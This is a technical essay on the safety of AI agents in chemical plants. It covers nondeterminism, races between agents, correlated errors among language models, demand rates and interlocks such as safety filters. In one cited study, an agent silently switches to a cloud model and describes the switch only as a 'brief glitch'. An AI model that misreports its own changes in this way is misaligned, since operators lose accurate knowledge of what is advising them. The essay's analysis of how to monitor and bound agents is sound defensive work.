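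One response is to treat the network's errors as if they were random and measure how often they occur. To show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100 upsets, engineers would need to test it on about 300 realistic upsets without a single failure, because a network that failed in 1 in 100 would have only about a 5% chance of doing that. For 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 upsets. The Bureau of Indian Standards annex accepts this kind of testing for AI, provided developers define the target probability and choose the test cases systematically. A simulator can easily generate 30,000 upsets, but only of the kinds its designers thought of.

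Some learned components are less opaque. If training produces a short formula, such as an estimate equal to the jacket temperature plus 0.8 times the feed rate, an engineer can check it against the physics and then treat it as conventional software. Larger models are more opaque and harder to check this way.

A controller that keeps learning loses constancy by design. It also loses most of the value of repeatability, because the same readings that open the cooling valve to 60% this week may open it to 50% next week. If the controller updates itself weekly and the plant tests it yearly, it will change 52 times between tests.

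The changes may not improve safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that continued learning can overemphasise common conditions and overlook extreme ones. An agent on the example reactor might run for years without encountering a cooling failure, and its response to one could deteriorate without anyone noticing. Some agents also try random actions to find better ones, which is dangerous if the agent is connected to a hazardous process.

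An example scheme in the technical report allows an AI to learn during operation only if it is separated from the safety function so that it can't affect it at all. An AI that changes how often the safety function has to act doesn't qualify. The energy agent in the earlier example would therefore have to stop learning before anyone connected it to the reactor, because its actions bring the temperature closer to the trip point.

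Even a frozen model can become less accurate when the plant changes. A replacement thermometer may read slightly differently, or the cooling water in summer may be warmer than any in the training data. A bad thermometer can also affect the trip, but a technician can check that one instrument against a reference, while the network's estimate depends on 20 instruments.

### A language model on someone else's server

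A hosted language model can lose all four properties. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that help run Microsoft's cloud network. According to the paper, an agent may act differently on identical inputs because it chooses its words partly at random, the surrounding text in its memory differs, or the supplier has updated the model.

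The response time depends on the length of the answer, the network and the load on the server, and sometimes no answer arrives. Du and Chan treat a slow answer as a delay and a failed request as a lost message, both of which engineers already allow for when controllers communicate over a network. Those methods require some knowledge of how long the delays can be and how often messages get lost, and a supplier may not guarantee either.

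A model can also change without an update. In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three language-model agents on a desktop computer, a phone and a small home server, which together controlled lights, switches and other household devices. When they sent the agent on the phone more sensor data than its local model could process, its software switched to a cloud provider's model without notifying anyone. Messages between the agents looked the same as before, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". A large upset on a plant produces the same kind of data surge, so the operator could be getting advice from a different model during the upset.

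A company can avoid much of this by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers. This restores constancy, though repeatability takes more work. A time limit on answers bounds the response time, but the plant then needs a plan for when no answer arrives in time.

### Why the answers vary at temperature zero

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible token and picks one partly at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same question ought to produce the same answer every time. In practice it often doesn't, because of rounding in the calculations.

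Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100 and six lots of 0.4. If it starts with 100, each step gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100, so the total stays at 100. If it adds the small numbers first, they make 2.4, and adding 100 gives 102.4, which it rounds to 102. If this total is the score for the token "open", and the token "hold" scores 101, the model will choose "hold" with the first order and "open" with the second. Real computers keep more digits, so this happens only when two scores are almost equal, but a long answer contains many tokens where it could happen. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

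Repeating the same matrix multiplication on one graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The paper therefore rejects a common explanation, that the order changes because graphics processors carry out many calculations in parallel and some finish sooner than others.

They identify batch size as the cause. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. A plant that asks the same question about its reactor, with the same readings, could get a different answer at 9 a.m. than at midnight because more people are using the server in the morning.

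To measure the effect, the researchers asked the language model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with answers of 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

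They then changed the software so that it always adds the numbers for one request in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The researchers had done little to optimise the repeatable software, so the slowdown may shrink.

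This result comes from one model answering one open-ended question, and the 80 texts did not necessarily differ in meaning, since Queens is part of New York City. A reply such as "148 °C" is much shorter than 102 tokens and may be far more stable, but a model that writes pages of reasoning first has many chances to diverge before it replies. A more useful study for plants would count how often the recommended setpoint or action changed.

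The fix also has limits. The result can still change with a different graphics processor or software version, as it can for an ordinary neural network. An agent that includes the time of day or its own past messages in each request never sends the same request twice. A repeatable model can also make the same error every time, although engineers can at least reproduce and investigate it.

### Races between repeatable agents

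Making every agent repeatable doesn't make a group of them repeatable, because the timing of their messages can change what they do.

Suppose the throughput and energy agents from the earlier example are frozen and fully repeatable. The owner has tried to fix their original conflict by having each agent announce its moves to the other. Before acting, an agent adds the effect of its own move to that of any announced move and holds back if the reactor would settle above 160 °C.

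Zhan and colleagues measured average message delays of about 36 and 64 milliseconds on two routes in their home-automation system. If the throughput agent's messages take 36 milliseconds and the energy agent's take 64, the result depends on when each agent decides.

| When the energy agent decides | What happens | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| More than 64 ms before the throughput agent | The throughput agent learns of the cooling cut and holds back | 159 °C |
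| Between 64 ms before and 36 ms after | Neither agent knows about the other's move, and both act | 168 °C |
| More than 36 ms after the throughput agent | The energy agent learns of the feed increase and holds back | 158 °C |

Programmers call this a race. The same two programs with the same temperature readings produce three different results, one of which sets off the alarm. The log would show that both agents followed their rules. Engineers using a simulator that delivered messages instantly would never see the 168 °C result.

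How often the race causes trouble depends on what triggers the agents. Suppose that once a day both act at random moments within the same hour. The dangerous window is 100 milliseconds long, so they have a 1 in 36,000 chance of hitting it each day and would do so about once a century. If both agents respond to the same event, such as a new electricity price on the hour, they could hit the window nearly every time.

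Slow agents have a much larger window for conflict. A language-model agent might read the plant's data, take two minutes to decide, and only then act and announce its action. Two such agents conflict whenever they start less than two minutes apart. If each starts at a random time in the same hour, they conflict about 1 time in 15, or roughly twice a month.

The problem would remain if each agent withdrew its move when it was notified of the other's. Both would withdraw, the reactor would return to 150 °C, and the agents could start the same race again.

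Communication failures make this worse. When Zhan and colleagues switched off the phone's wireless connection, its agent was out of contact for about 36 seconds before a backup link took over. They also saw agents keep separate copies of shared information, and the copies diverged because nothing checked them for conflicts. On the reactor, an energy agent with an outdated copy might keep using the normal feed rate long after the throughput agent had raised it.

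A safety controller avoids races because its scan cycle runs every step in a fixed order. Agents can do something similar by taking turns, so that the energy agent starts to decide only after the throughput agent has acted and its message has arrived. This makes their joint behaviour repeatable as long as each agent's own behaviour is repeatable. However, a fast agent has to wait for a slow one, and the designers need a rule for what happens if an agent misses its turn.

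### The case for bounding only the outcome

Vendors of industrial AI often reply that plants have never been fully deterministic and don't need to be. Beneke makes this argument in full in *The Myth of Non-Determinism*. He is marketing lead at XMPro, which sells software for industrial agents.

He points out that two equally competent engineers may handle the same equipment failure differently, and that an ordinary control loop responds differently from day to day because of sensor noise and valve friction. Plants accept this variation because it stays within limits. Similarly, it is acceptable for an agent to reason differently each time as long as fixed rules check each proposed action before it is carried out. The control system can still reject an action that passes those checks, and the safety system has the final veto.

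The argument is sound for advice and for setpoints within a suitable range. For example, fixed logic might confine a reactor's setpoint to between 145 and 152 °C. An agent that requests 148 °C one day and 150 °C the next may waste some energy, but nobody needs to know why the setpoint changed, because the temperature loop can hold either value safely.

Malik and colleagues report a working example from outside the process industries. Their agents can only read data from the network's core systems. To change anything there, an agent has to request a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. The company counted no unauthorised changes in eight months, with more than 20 agents and 60 playbooks. This shows that the permissions held, but not that the agents always picked the right playbook. A correct procedure can still do damage at the wrong time. For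 example, a tested sequence for starting up the reactor's feed would be harmless on most days but dangerous during a cooling failure.

For the same reason, every value in the range has to be safe in combination with whatever else can vary. The two agents that took the reactor to 168 °C were both within their limits. Beneke claims that having agents reach consensus before they act prevents races, but he offers no test results. Consensus would prevent the race described above if neither agent acted until the other had agreed. He acknowledges that a consensus process also has to allow for timing and for agents that wait on each other indefinitely.

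His comparison with human operators supports less than he suggests. The reactor's calculation already allows for human variability by assuming that the operator fails 1 time in 10, compared with 1 in 100 for the trip. If an AI whose behavior varies replaced the operator, engineers would have to show that it meets even that modest standard of failing no more than 1 time in 10.

The comparison with control loops is incomplete because neural networks are harder to analyse. An engineer can calculate how far sensor noise will move the valve in an ordinary loop, but has to test a neural network to find out.

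Beneke also says that agents propose actions that other systems carry out, and that they don't open valves or change setpoints unless they are part of a certified system. That may be true of his company's products, but the AI at Yokkaichi and Fadhili moves valves directly.

The safety system's veto depends on a trip that fails 1 time in 100 when it has to act. Suppose that a varying agent, always within its limits, caused trouble on the reactor once a year, compared with once in 10 years for the cooling control. If the other layers stayed the same, the calculated frequency of a rupture would rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 a year. The reactor would then meet its target with no margin.

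Bounding the outcome can't replace determinism in the trip. The trip has only two outputs, feed valve open and feed valve closed, and each is sometimes correct. An open valve is normal at 150 °C and dangerous at 175 °C, so a list of permitted outputs gives no protection. The limit would have to depend on the temperature, for example "closed at 170 °C or above", and whatever enforced that rule would be the real trip. An AI could still work beside it if all it could do was close the valve early. A wrong prediction would then stop production without preventing the trip from acting.

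## Independence between protection layers and between agents

Even a fully deterministic trip fails about 1 time in 100. The calculation showing that the example reactor meets its target multiplies that figure by the failure probabilities of the other layers, which is correct only if the layers fail independently.

Two layers can fail together more often than their average failure rates imply, even if neither affects the other. Suppose the trip and the relief valve each fail 1 time in 100 on average, but the quality of maintenance varies. In good years each fails 1 time in 1,000, and in bad years 19 times in 1,000. If half the years are bad, the chance that both fail is the average of 0.001² and 0.019², or about 1.8 in 10,000. Multiplying the two averages gives only 1 in 10,000. The gap is the variance of the failure probability, so it grows as conditions vary more.

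Engineers therefore try to remove whatever two layers have in common, starting with sensors, logic, power and people. The reactor's trip already has its own thermometer and logic box, and a power cut triggers it instead of disabling it. Different technicians can calibrate the two thermometers, so that one person misreading the instructions doesn't make both inaccurate. The relief valve is more independent still, because it works on a different physical principle.

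Protection layers are never completely separate. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) point out that instrumented safeguards tend to share design principles, surroundings and maintenance procedures. Their study responds to a Norwegian petroleum industry rule that requires "sufficient independence between barriers" but leaves companies to work out how much is sufficient.

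### The beta factor

Engineers usually measure the dependence that remains despite separation with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that share a cause with failures of other components of the same kind. If a component fails at a rate λ, the independent part of that rate is (1 − β)λ and the common part is βλ.

Suppose the reactor's owner adds a second trip identical to the first. If the two failed independently, both would fail on 1 demand in 10,000. With a β of 12%, a common cause disables both on 0.12 × 0.01 = 0.0012 of demands, and independent failures add (0.88 × 0.01)², or about 0.0001. The pair therefore fails on about 1 demand in 800, so the second trip reduces the risk by a factor of about 8 instead of 100.

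The 12% is an estimate for real shutdown valves. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with operating staff.

| Equipment | β suggested by the field data | β in a 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 12% | 5% |
| Relief valves | 11% | 5% |
| Sensors for level, pressure, temperature and flow | 15% | 6% |
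| Gas detectors | 15% | 7% |
| Fire dampers | 20% | 5% |

All the new values are also above the range of 1% to 10% for field equipment that exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems* attributes to IEC 61508. They are averages over very different sites, some of which had no common-cause failures in a given equipment group while others had many. The research institute behind the study has since updated its figures in SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021). Still, engineers who assumed 5% on these installations would have been too optimistic about their duplicated equipment.

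### Two AI checkers

Now suppose two AI checkers monitor the reactor's readings for faults such as weakened cooling, and each misses 1 fault in 100 (again an illustrative figure).

| Share of misses with a common cause | Chance that both miss a fault |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 2 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30% | About 3 in 1,000 |

Suppose two layers or agents each have a 0.01 probability of a miss, and 30% of those misses have a common cause. The probability that both miss from a common cause is 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, and independent misses add only 0.007², or about 0.00005. The total is about thirty times the 0.0001 expected if all misses were independent. Even a 1% common-cause share roughly doubles the risk.

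Adding a third checker of the same kind would hardly help, because in this simple model the common causes affect all three, and the chance that they all miss a fault stays at about 3 in 1,000. If the three checkers were independent, that chance would be only 1 in a million.

A plant can rule out a dependence this strong with a fairly small trial. If both checkers missed the same 3 faults in every 1,000, a trial with 1,000 realistic faults would have only a 5% chance of producing no joint miss. Supporting the figure of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 faults, as it would for a single neural network. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at all at the much higher reliability that life-critical software needs. They also find the subjective arguments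 for the assumption too weak to make it an axiom.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers hoped for similar independence long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the programs vote on each result. The combined system should be highly reliable if the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that a single set wouldn't filter out mistakes the versions shared. All 27 then ran on the same million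 random cases.

Individually, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 cases of joint failure, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance.

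Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of those cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, which is the same effect as the reactor's bad maintenance years. They didn't blame the specification, which had already been used in an earlier experiment.

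Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misrepresenting it. The original claim was limited to one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence calculation but did not claim that voting was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write programs. They used 23 language models and three programming languages, for 69 attempts at the original specification. Of the 48 programs that passed the 200-case screen, 27 had no failures in a million cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, whereas 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

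Programs written with different tools or in different languages often made the same mistake. In 158 pairs of programs from two different coding tools, both programs failed at least once, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common error was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification requires. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle will contain them.

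Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the mean fell from 387 failures for one program to 131 for a group. They consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. But much of the gain comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 average about 173 failures, so the improvement is modest for a company that would have rejected the worst program anyway. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

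### Errors that language models share

A checker in a plant has to judge a live situation, which is different from writing a program once. The closest measurements of this task come from studies in which many language models answer the same questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

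Shared mistakes matter when one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used a model as the judge, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it shared the mistake. An AI that reviews another agent's plan for a reactor would be least useful when both make the same mistake.

The 60% describes only pairs where both are already wrong, so it is not a beta factor, which also depends on how often both are wrong at once. The correlation between errors, ρ, is a better measure for the two checkers. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they always fail together. If each checker misses a share p of faults, both miss a share p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 0.01 and ρ at 0.3, that is about 3 in 1,000, almost exactly the result for a β of 30%.

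*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured such correlations for up to 67 models from 21 providers. The averages were 0.25 on science questions, 0.27 on programming problems and 0.53 on mathematics, so the 30% in the example is realistic. But the models got these questions wrong far more often than 1 time in 100, and the correlation may be higher or lower for rarer errors.

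With three or more checkers, knowing the correlation of every pair is not enough. Suppose two plants each test three checkers on four faults.

| | Checker A misses | Checker B misses | Checker C misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North plant | Faults 1 and 2 | Faults 1 and 3 | Faults 1 and 4 | Fault 1 |
| South plant | Faults 1 and 2 | Faults 1 and 3 | Faults 2 and 3 | None |

At each plant, every checker misses two faults and every pair of checkers has exactly one miss in common, so the pairwise correlations are the same. But only the north plant has a fault that every checker misses. Pairwise correlations don't reveal this difference, so a company has to count directly the faults that the whole group misses.

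Chen examined 67 models' answers to 330 mathematics problems and found 17 problems (5.2%) that every model got wrong. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The count is small, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a joint failure. The paper is also a preprint by a single author at a company. Its comparison of question formats may be the most relevant result for plants, because a checker that has to work out why a reactor is heating up has no list of answers to choose from. On 79 science questions, at least one model always found the right answer when given options, but without them every model was wrong on 10.

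Voting among models can give worse results than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Asking one model several times reduces only its random errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used 15 small models to make rough numerical estimates. The random scatter in the answers was practically uncorrelated, so averaging would remove it. But the models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the measure, and averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share.

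Buying the second checker from a different company has only a small measured benefit. In that estimation study, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. On a mix of standard tests, Chen found average correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. If those values applied to the reactor's checkers, changing vendor would reduce joint misses from about 5.3 to 4.6 in 1,000.

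Better models can still be the safer choice even if their errors are more alike. If two better models each missed 1 fault in 200 and half of those misses had a common cause, both would miss about 2.5 faults in 1,000, fewer than the original 3. Multiplying their individual rates would give 1 in 40,000, which is far too low because it assumes the misses are independent.

### What agents on one plant share

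Agents at the same plant may have more in common than models in a test, because they also share equipment and instructions. Reid and colleagues warn of shared blind spots, which the reactor's two checkers could develop in at least five ways.

| What both checkers use | How both could miss a cooling failure |
|---|---|
| Base model | The model tends to mistake a slow temperature rise for a drifting sensor |
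| Training data | The simulator that produced the data never included a blocked cooling jacket |
| Prompts | An engineer copied the wrong temperature limit into both sets of instructions |
| Sensor feeds | Both rely on one thermometer, which reads 15 °C low |
| Network gateway | A fault in the gateway keeps sending both the last normal readings |

A company can separate the sensors and gateways with ordinary engineering and have different people write the prompts, but the model and its training data are harder to separate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, calls vendor labels weak evidence that models are independent. Vendors train on overlapping public text, adapt the same base models and evaluate against the same tests. The paper reports that mixing models has made failures less correlated, but has improved reliability by less than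 half as much as independence would predict.

It also advises measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes. On a plant, that includes unplanned changes. Zhan and colleagues saw an overloaded household agent switch from its local model to a cloud provider's without notice. If two checkers with different local models used the same cloud model as a backup, a large upset could leave both running on that one model.

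*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a failure in which the average correlation between AI judges falls while wrong majorities become more common. An engineer watching only the average would mistake this for greater independence. Joint misses on the faults that matter most, such as loss of cooling, therefore need to be counted separately.

A second checker that works by a different method is probably more useful than a second language model. For example, a short program could multiply the flow of cooling water by its rise in temperature to find how much heat the jacket removes, then compare that with the heat the feed should produce. The program would miss faults that a language model might catch, but it shares no training data with one. It still needs its own sensors, because a false reading from a shared flow sensor would cause errors in both.

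### How often the trip has to act

The calculation also depends on the demand rate, which is how often a protection layer has to act. An AI can change this rate without touching any safety equipment. If the trip fails 1 time in 100 and has to act once in 10 years, it fails when needed once in 1,000 years. If it has to act twice a year, simple multiplication gives one such failure in 50 years.

An optimiser can raise the demand rate by running the plant closer to its limits, where production is often higher or energy use lower. Suppose disturbances raise the reactor's temperature by 20 °C or more once in 10 years, and by 12 °C or more twice a year. If the reactor normally runs at 150 °C, only the larger rises reach the trip at 170 °C. If an agent runs it at 158 °C, a rise of 12 °C also reaches the trip, and the demand rate goes from 0.1 to 2 a year.

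At 158 °C, a rise of only 2 °C also sets off the alarm. To spare the operator, the owner passes the alarm to the agents that run the reactor. The company can then no longer claim credit for the alarm as a separate protection layer, because an agent that caused an upset by misjudging the process is likely to misjudge the alarm too, as is an operator correcting their own mistake.

The reactor's target rupture frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year. The calculation now gives these results, as multiples of that target.

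| Upsets a year | Alarm credited with stopping 9 in 10 | No credit for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 |

The original design, at the top left, is ten times better than its target. Losing the alarm uses up that margin, and the extra upsets alone take the reactor to twice its target. Together, the two changes give 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000 a year, which is twenty times the target even though the trip and relief valve work as well as before.

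### Above one demand a year

At two demands a year, the simple product gives an upper estimate. According to a summary of IEC 61511 by NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and research institute, a safety function is in low-demand mode if it has to act no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if it has to act more often. A function that keeps the process safe as part of normal operation is in continuous mode. For high-demand and continuous functions, engineers use the frequency of dangerous failures per hour instead of the probability of failure on demand.

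Multiplying the demand rate by the trip's average probability of failure can count one broken trip several times. The reactor's trip breaks 0.02 times a year, and the plant tests it yearly, so its average probability of failure is about 0.01. With ten demands a year, the product is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 failures a year, five times the breakdown rate. In practice, the first demand after a breakdown reveals it, and the plant repairs the trip. Analog Devices' *Hazardous event rate* states that hazardous events can't be more frequent than the safety function's undetected dangerous failures.

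At two demands a year, the simple product is 0.02 failures a year, which equals the ceiling. The true figure is lower because the yearly test finds some breakdowns before a demand occurs. If demands arrive at random, about 57% of breakdowns are followed by a demand before the next test. The trip therefore fails when needed about 0.011 times a year (0.02 × 0.57). With the relief valve, the frequency of a rupture is about 1.1 in 10,000 a year. The simple product overstates the risk by about three quarters, but the corrected frequency is still eleven times the reactor's target.

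With yearly tests, the risk does not change suddenly when the demand rate passes one a year. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the distinction between low and high demand "somewhat arbitrary". An older definition in IEC 61508, quoted in Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High Demand Or Continuous Mode Of Operation?*, also required low-demand functions to act no more than twice per proof test, which is the rate at which the simple product reaches the ceiling.

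The change of mode still matters in practice, partly because some devices are certified for only one mode. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, says the process industries expect low demand because other layers reduce how often each safety function is needed. If the owner counts every breakdown as a failure when the trip is needed, as the ceiling allows, the trip must have no more than 0.001 dangerous failures a year to meet the target. The present trip has 0.02, so the owner would need to install one twenty times more reliable or restore the lost layers.

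### Whether better control would reduce demands

An AI that controls the reactor well might make the trip act less often. Many upsets start as small disturbances that a controller handles badly, and an agent that notices a change in feed sooner could stop them from growing. The agent also doesn't get tired or leave a loop in manual mode by mistake. The drop in manual interventions at Yokkaichi and Fadhili is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the safety system had to act.

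How often the reactor reaches its trip temperature depends on how the owner uses the agent's better control. Suppose the trip is set at 170 °C and the agent reduces the reactor's normal temperature swings by 40%. If the reactor stays at 150 °C, the swings will reach the trip less often. If the owner raises the operating temperature to 158 °C, the distance to the trip also falls by 40%, from 20 °C to 12 °C, and the swings will reach it about as often as before.

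Better control doesn't make a pump failure less likely, however. After a complete loss of cooling, a reactor at 158 °C reaches the trip in 24 minutes, compared with 40 minutes from 150 °C. The operator still has 20 minutes between alarm and trip, but the control system has only 4 minutes to correct the problem before the alarm, down from 20. Better control and narrower margins can therefore make small upsets less frequent and large ones more serious, and a total count of alarms would not show this change.

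Both positions rest on argument so far, but plant records could settle the question. A company would need the date and cause of every demand on its safety system for several years before and after it installed the AI, along with the setpoint, the production rate and any changes to the trip limits. It should also record near misses, such as every time the reactor passed 165 °C, because they happen much more often than trips. Comparison with similar units without AI would show whether new equipment or a different feed explained any change.

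A serious increase in the demand rate would become evident fairly soon. If the true rate were two demands a year, there would be only a 5% chance of going 18 months without one. Supporting the original figure of 0.1 a year would again take 30 years on one reactor, but only 18 months on 20 similar ones.

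## Limits and interlocks between the agents and the plant

The trip is needed less often if harmful commands never reach the valves. An owner can put several barriers between an AI agent and a valve, each of which passes, changes or blocks commands. All of them except the trip normally run in the basic control system or on a computer beside it, so they can make upsets rarer but can't replace the safety system.

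### Six barriers on the way to a valve

| Barrier | What it reads | What it blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range clamp | The requested value | A setpoint of 165 °C when the range is 145 to 152 °C | Values that are in range but wrong at that moment |
| Rate limit | The requested value, the last accepted value and the time | A sudden jump of 5 °C | A slow drift to the same value |
| Permissive | One or two plant conditions | Opening the feed valve while no cooling water is flowing | Any danger outside those conditions |
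| Simulation check | Current readings and a model of the plant | A command that the model predicts will take the reactor past 160 °C | Faults that the model leaves out |
| Safety filter | The temperature and a model of how fast it will change | A command that uses up the remaining margin too quickly | Errors in the thermometer or the model |
| Hard-wired trip | Its own thermometer | All feed at 170 °C or above, whatever the source of the command | Harm that doesn't raise that temperature |

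The designer of a range clamp has to decide whether it replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest permitted one or rejects it. Suppose an agent gets one digit wrong and sends 250 °C instead of 150 °C. If the clamp replaces the value, the reactor heats to 152 °C, the highest permitted setting, whereas if the clamp rejects it, the last setpoint stays in force.

Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey of AI in plants, recommends rejecting values outside equipment limits, according to Help Net Security. He also recommends capping how fast values can change, flagging values outside the normal operating range and having a person approve safety-related changes. Plant engineers should find rejecting out-of-limit values familiar, because control systems already check operators' entries against equipment specifications.

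A rate limit can do harm if it restricts increases and cuts equally. Suppose an agent immediately detects a complete loss of cooling but can reduce the feed by only 1 percentage point a minute. The reactor still reaches its trip temperature after about 55 minutes. If the agent could shut the feed immediately, the temperature would hardly rise. The limit on feed should therefore be strict for increases and loose for cuts.

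A permissive is a condition that must be true before the control system accepts a command. If the program checks for cooling water only when the feed valve opens, it won't respond if the water stops an hour later. An interlock that keeps checking would close the valve.

A simulation check can catch combined and delayed effects, but only if it simulates enough time. When the throughput and energy agents both moved to their limits in the earlier example, the reactor took about two and a half hours to reach its alarm. A simulation that stopped after one hour would predict about 155 °C and pass both moves.

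Commands pass through the other barriers but not through the hard-wired trip. The trip has its own wires from sensor to logic to valve, so no message on the plant network can hold the feed valve open.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter changes a command only as much as needed to keep the process within a limit, so it leaves a safe command unchanged. In Du and Chan's scheme for language-model supervisors, every output of the model passes through such a filter before it takes effect.

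A common design uses a control barrier function, *h*, which measures the margin to the limit. The filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast the margin is changing and α is a constant that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it runs out.

Suppose the owner of the example reactor wants to keep it from passing 160 °C, so the margin *h* is 160 °C minus the temperature. With α at 0.01 per minute, the margin may shrink by at most 1% of its current size each minute. The temperature may rise by up to 0.1 °C a minute at 150 °C, up to 0.02 °C a minute at 158 °C, and not at all at 160 °C.

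In one step of the filter, the reactor is at 158 °C, the energy agent has cut the cooling by 10%, and the throughput agent requests 10% more feed. Without cooling, normal feed heats the reactor by 0.5 °C a minute, so 110% feed would heat it by 0.55 °C. The reduced cooling offsets 0.5 × 0.9 × 88 ÷ 80 = 0.495 °C a minute, where 88 ÷ 80 reflects that the reactor is now 88 °C hotter than its jacket instead of the usual 80 °C. The net rise would be 0.055 °C a minute, nearly three times the permitted 0.02 °C. The filter therefore limits the feed to 103%, which reduces the net rise to 0.515 − 0.495 = 0.02 °C a minute.

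Both agents were within their 10% limits, so a clamp on each would have let the commands through. The filter detects the problem because it works from the temperature that both agents affect, whichever agent caused the rise. The reactor should have only one such filter. If each agent had its own, each filter could permit a rise of 0.02 °C a minute, for a total of twice the limit.

The result also depends on the filter's model. If deposits weakened the cooling by a further 20% and nobody updated the model, the filter would overestimate the heat that the jacket removes. It would still reduce the feed as the temperature rose, to a little over 90% of normal, but the reactor would level off at about 171 °C, so the trip would act first. A filter could detect this error by comparing the predicted temperature rise with the measured one.

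A filter also needs at least one available command that satisfies the condition. In the example reactor, closing the feed valve always satisfies it. A batch reactor that receives all its ingredients at the start has no feed to shut off, so a filter might have no safe command left after a loss of cooling.

### Sharing one margin between two agents

The agents' separate limits failed because each agent could raise the temperature by nearly all of the 10 °C between normal and the alarm. A 10% increase in feed would add 8 °C, and a 10% cut in cooling would add 9 °C.

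If both agents may move by the same percentage, *x*, their combined effect is 0.8*x* + 0.9*x*. This equals 10 °C when *x* is about 5.9%, compared with the original 10%. Equal limits are one of several ways to divide the margin.

| Rule | Largest increase in feed | Largest cut in cooling | Highest steady temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set separately | 10% | 10% | 168 °C |
| Equal shares | 5.9% | 5.9% | 160 °C |
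| Cooling stays at its normal setting | 10% | None | 158 °C |
| Cooling has priority | About 1% | 10% | 160 °C |

In practice, the owner would keep some of the 10 °C in reserve, because a reactor that settles at 160 °C sets off its alarm. The shares also shrink as the number of agents grows. If each of ten agents added 0.9 °C for every 1% it moved, each could move by only about 1.1%.

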